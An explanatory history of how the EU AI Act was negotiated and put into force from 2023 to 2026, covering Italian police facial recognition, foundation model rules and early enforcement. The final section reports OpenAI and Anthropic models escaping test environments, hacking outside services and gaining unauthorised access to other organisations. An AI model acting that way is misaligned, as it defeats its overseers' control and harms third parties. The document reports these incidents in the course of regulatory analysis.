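In early 2026 the Italian parliament extended a moratorium on facial recognition in public places to 31 December 2027. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the extension as a protection for privacy and free expression. But the moratorium exempts police work, subject to the data protection authority's opinion. A law of September 2025 had also required the government to write rules for police use of AI.

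The Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the first draft of those rules, went to the Senate on 24 June. It used all three of the Act's exceptions but divided them between two procedures.

In cases involving threats or missing people, Article 8 let senior police officers apply to a public prosecutor for approval. The approval had to state the purpose, the area and the people sought. It could last up to 15 days, with extensions of the same length. In an emergency, the police could tell the prosecutor orally, start at once and apply within 24 hours. The prosecutor then had another 24 hours to decide.

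For suspects and fugitives, a new Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure required a judge's approval, at the prosecutor's request, and set an extendable 15-day limit. In an emergency, the police had 12 hours to send their request to the prosecutor, who had 24 hours to ask the judge to confirm it, and the judge had 48 hours to decide. If the police broke the rules under either procedure, courts could not use the results.

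Critics questioned whether a prosecutor was independent enough to approve these searches. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) notes that a judge grants such approvals in other areas of criminal procedure, because the prosecutor represents one side. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2021 Estonian case that a prosecutor who directs an investigation cannot authorise access to phone records, which gave critics a useful precedent. The government had a partial answer, since Article 8 concerned prevention and rescue rather than prosecution, and Italian prosecutors already authorise preventive wiretaps. Still, the prosecutor who approves a search for a terrorist may later have to prosecute the person it finds.

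Article 10 of the draft caused more trouble. It allowed police to add facial recognition to existing security cameras and switch it on after a crime to identify people already under suspicion. But at places and events with particular security needs, the system could process the biometric data of everyone who entered and store it for seven days, with their names and, where available, seat numbers. The organisers could pay for the equipment and lend it to the police. A police officer was responsible for the later search, so no judge had to approve it.

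The government classed this as post identification, since faces would be compared only after a crime. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, called it mass surveillance of people under no suspicion, including those at political demonstrations, and argued that the government had evaded the Act by postponing only the comparison. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission to the Chamber of Deputies, asked for the whole article to be deleted. The government had a fair point about the Act's definitions, because identification requires a comparison, which comes after the data is collected. Its position was weaker under data protection law, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, because almost everyone in a stadium has nothing to do with any crime.

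Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) reported that the Chamber halted its vote on the text on 30 July after criticism from the opposition. In the same week, a European Commission spokesperson said that the Act prohibited facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces and that the Commission did not want AI to track people's everyday movements. The prime minister's office replied that Italy would continue to respect EU law, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). The Act's ban is less absolute than the spokesperson's statement. Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026) set out its three exceptions alongside the warning, and most of Italy's draft relied on them. The warning put political pressure on Italy but was not a legal finding against a particular article.

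The draft also divided the governing coalition. Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) describes a week of clashes between Fratelli d'Italia, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, and Forza Italia, a smaller partner that belongs to the EPP. The two parties compromised, and the cabinet approved the amended decree on 4 August.

The most important change was to Article 10. Police can keep ordinary images from squares, stadiums and marches for seven days, but cannot process the faces biometrically in advance. They can run facial recognition on the recordings only after a crime, and only to confirm the identity of someone already under suspicion. No permanent biometric archive is allowed. For live searches, police have to build a database for each operation and delete it when the approval expires.

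The government also presented a double check by prosecutor and judge as a new safeguard. Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister from Forza Italia, said the two would share control "in a diversified way", but did not explain how. The double check may have changed very little, because the June draft had already divided approvals between prosecutors and judges. Il Post, citing the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reported that prosecutors would still approve searches under Article 8.

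In September the decree was still awaiting publication in the official gazette. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* identified another problem, an imprecisely defined exception to the duty to delete data that police had collected without authorisation. If courts read the exception broadly, police would have less to lose by starting a search without approval.

On 1 October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy had begun using the technology, while the FRA was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance. "Switches on" could mean that the police had started searching or only that they now had the legal power to do so. There are no published figures yet for Italian searches, matches or arrests.

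### The Digital Omnibus

While Italy was writing its decree, the EU was amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Two of the EPP members who had argued for the police exceptions in June 2023 had leading roles, Kokalari as one of the two rapporteurs and Zarzalejos as chair of the civil liberties committee. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026. The text entered into force on 27 July, according to Padella's *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* (2026).

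The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and toys. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) lists law enforcement among the areas with the December 2027 date.

This almost certainly delays the safeguards on post identification too, because Article 26(10) is one of the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. Until December 2027, police searching recorded footage would have to follow data protection law and any national rules, but not the Act's requirement for approval within 48 hours. A government that wanted to identify demonstrators from still images, as Hungary's did in 2025, would have another 16 months before that requirement applied. Italy's limits on recorded footage are in its own decree, so they do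 not depend on the EU's timetable.

Live searches are less affected, since Article 5 already applies and contains its own approval rule. The impact assessment may be a weak point. Article 5 requires one before a live search, but Article 27, which details what it must contain, is among the postponed duties.

The Omnibus also added a ban to Article 5, the first addition since the Act's adoption. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or show them in sexual acts without their consent. The proposal became urgent after users of the chatbot Grok made millions of non-consensual deepfakes within a few days at the start of 2026. EU law already required member states to criminalise sharing some such images, but the new ban targets the companies that supply the tools. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance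 told Köver that the restriction to identifiable people could create loopholes. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service.

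## Foundation models from the trilogues to enforcement, June 2023 to December 2026

MEPs had argued far less about foundation models than about facial recognition, but by November 2023 disagreement over the foundation model rules in Article 28b had brought the trilogues close to collapse. Parliament's groups had agreed on those rules, but the member states' governments had not accepted them, and that autumn the three largest member states came to oppose binding duties for foundation models.

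The Council had previously been moving toward stricter rules. According to Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023), the French presidency of the Council added duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems. The Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk requirements to such AI. Both steps came in 2022, when France did not yet have a prominent model developer of its own to protect. Mistral AI, a Paris company, was founded in April 2023.

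### The companies' letter

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives and others sent the EU institutions an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Parliament's text would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases", drive companies and investors out of Europe and open a productivity gap with the United States. They wanted the law to state only broad principles, with an expert EU body working out and updating the details. They accepted some obligations, including safety testing of new models before release, which they said "must be enforced".

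The signatories included Mistral's three founders, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was by then advising Mistral. Many others, such as the heads of Renault, Siemens and Carrefour, ran companies more likely to use foundation models than to train them. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023) quotes Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who warned that without the Act the full weight of compliance would also fall on developers and deployers. Her warning should have interested these executives, because a carmaker that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model.

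Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, told Shin that Google and its peers had "an armada of lawyers" and that start-ups would suffer most. This was a better objection, because Article 28b applied equally to large companies and start-ups.

Model developers also lobbied in private. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reported that 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. The campaign group blamed Big Tech for the governments' change of course. Its figure measures access to the Commission, not to the French, German and Italian governments that changed course. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha may have influenced those governments more than Big Tech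 did.

### France, Germany and Italy change course

After the trilogue of 24 October, a compromise seemed close. Parliament had given up uniform rules for all foundation models in favour of tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful. On 5 November Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a draft that would have required every provider to document its models and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" later, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act.

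The stricter tier would have applied mainly to American companies. Even so, France, Germany and Italy led objections to any rules on foundation models at a Council working party on 9 November. Parliament's representatives broke off talks two hours early because they saw nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, left the room giving the deal at most a 10 per cent chance, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

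The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper on 18 November. They asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Rinke, 2023, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*). Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and a European body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. Euractiv (2023) reported that the governments would consider them only after systematic breaches and an impact assessment.

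The governments mainly argued that the risk lies in how people use AI. The same model can suggest a recipe or rank job applicants, and the Act already treated the second use as high-risk. "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology", said Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister. The governments also feared that untested rules would hold back Mistral and Aleph Alpha just as they were starting to catch up. Aleph Alpha, which came last in Stanford's test, had the most to improve on disclosure.

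Parliament's side reacted angrily. An unnamed official called the paper "a declaration of war", and Table.Media reported that the proposal had met with rejection in Parliament. Benifei had said on 15 November that leaving the details to a future AI body and implementing acts might unblock the talks, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario". Tudorache wanted to avoid both under-regulating and over-regulating. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that an AI Act that did not cover foundation models would be seen as a "historic failure".

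The governments' argument was sound for harms that depend on context, such as discrimination in hiring. It worked less well for faults that downstream companies cannot see or repair, or for abilities such as finding security holes in software, which a criminal can exploit without deploying any high-risk system. The argument about European competitors was weak against a tier aimed mostly at American companies, unless Mistral and Aleph Alpha expected to reach it soon. It looked weaker still in February 2024, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment.

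But Parliament could not ignore the three governments, which needed only one ally to block the Act in the Council. A blocking minority requires at least four states representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and the three already represented about 47 per cent.

On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept two tiers, used computing power as the first measure of systemic risk, and added codes of practice. It did not mention penalties. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that negotiators used this text as their new basis and reached provisional terms on these models by early on 7 December. They took longer to settle police use of biometrics.

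### The compromise

The final law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Under Article 53, every provider of such a model must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give downstream developers the information they need to understand the model and meet their own obligations;
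- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightholders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

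The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its capabilities and reach, and can change the threshold.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the two sets of documentation if they publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

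The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises these rules across the EU. Codes of practice set out how providers can meet them. In this compromise, the three governments obtained a voluntary code, while Parliament kept binding duties and fines to back it.

| Duty in Article 28b | Result | In the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and mitigate risks | Weakened | Only for models with systemic risk |
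| Govern training data | Mostly dropped | Providers document data sources and checks for bias |
| Achieve appropriate performance, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity | Weakened | Evaluation and cybersecurity, only for systemic risk |
| Involve independent experts | Dropped | Partly restored by the code of practice |
| Reduce energy use and waste | Mostly dropped | Providers document energy use |
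| Write documentation and instructions | Survived | Exemption for most open models |
| Set up a quality management system | Dropped | No equivalent for models |
| Register the model in an EU database | Dropped | The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Survived | Applies to providers of AI systems |
| Prevent illegal content | Dropped | No equivalent |
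| Summarise copyrighted training data | Strengthened | Covers all training content |

Dropping the register reduced what the public can learn more than any other change. Providers still have to record much of what they would have entered there, but mainly for the authorities. The maximum fine, however, rose by half, to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### Counting to 10²⁵

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to correct the model.

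| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama would have crossed the threshold if it had been trained on about 24 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so its estimated training compute is about a third of the threshold. DeepSeek nevertheless reported results close to those of leading closed models when it released V3 in December 2024.

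That is the threshold's main weakness. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because newer small models often outperform older large ones. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, supported using computing power as a first filter, because regulators can measure it early, but not to decide what precautions a model needs. The Act comes fairly close to this advice, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add smaller models, though the Commission has to notice them first.

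The threshold may also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Raising it would reduce that number, but more models like DeepSeek-V3 would fall outside the presumption.

### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups. Lobbying over the details resumed. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

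The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its chapter on safety and security applies to those whose models pose systemic risk. That chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Signatories must assess these risks before releasing a model, generally with independent outside evaluators, and set out in advance which levels of risk they will not accept.

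OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties, but it has to show by other means that it does.

Signing gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard would. According to Marcelin's briefing, only these official technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

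### The first enforcement

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also fine a provider for a misleading answer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect.

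According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked more than 30 companies how they complied with the copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none. The duty to publish these summaries, which Parliament had strengthened, was therefore working poorly a year after it began, though some of the missing summaries may be for older models that do not need one yet.

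Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index for 2025 also found little openness about training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to 40, although the researchers had changed their criteria.

Providers of the most advanced models received questions about security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Several incidents had already made these questions urgent. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The duty to report already applied, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

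That summer another OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms the requests. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

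It is uncertain how far the Act covers such cases. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading makes sense for a model that the provider later releases, because risk assessment after release would come too late. It is harder to defend for an experimental model that never reaches the market, and recalling such a model would achieve nothing. The code offers another basis for action, since OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to reassess risks after serious incidents.

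Benifei told Soares that the AI Office had the powers it needed but lacked political backing, resources and expertise. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson had raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases". By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no order to restrict or recall a model.
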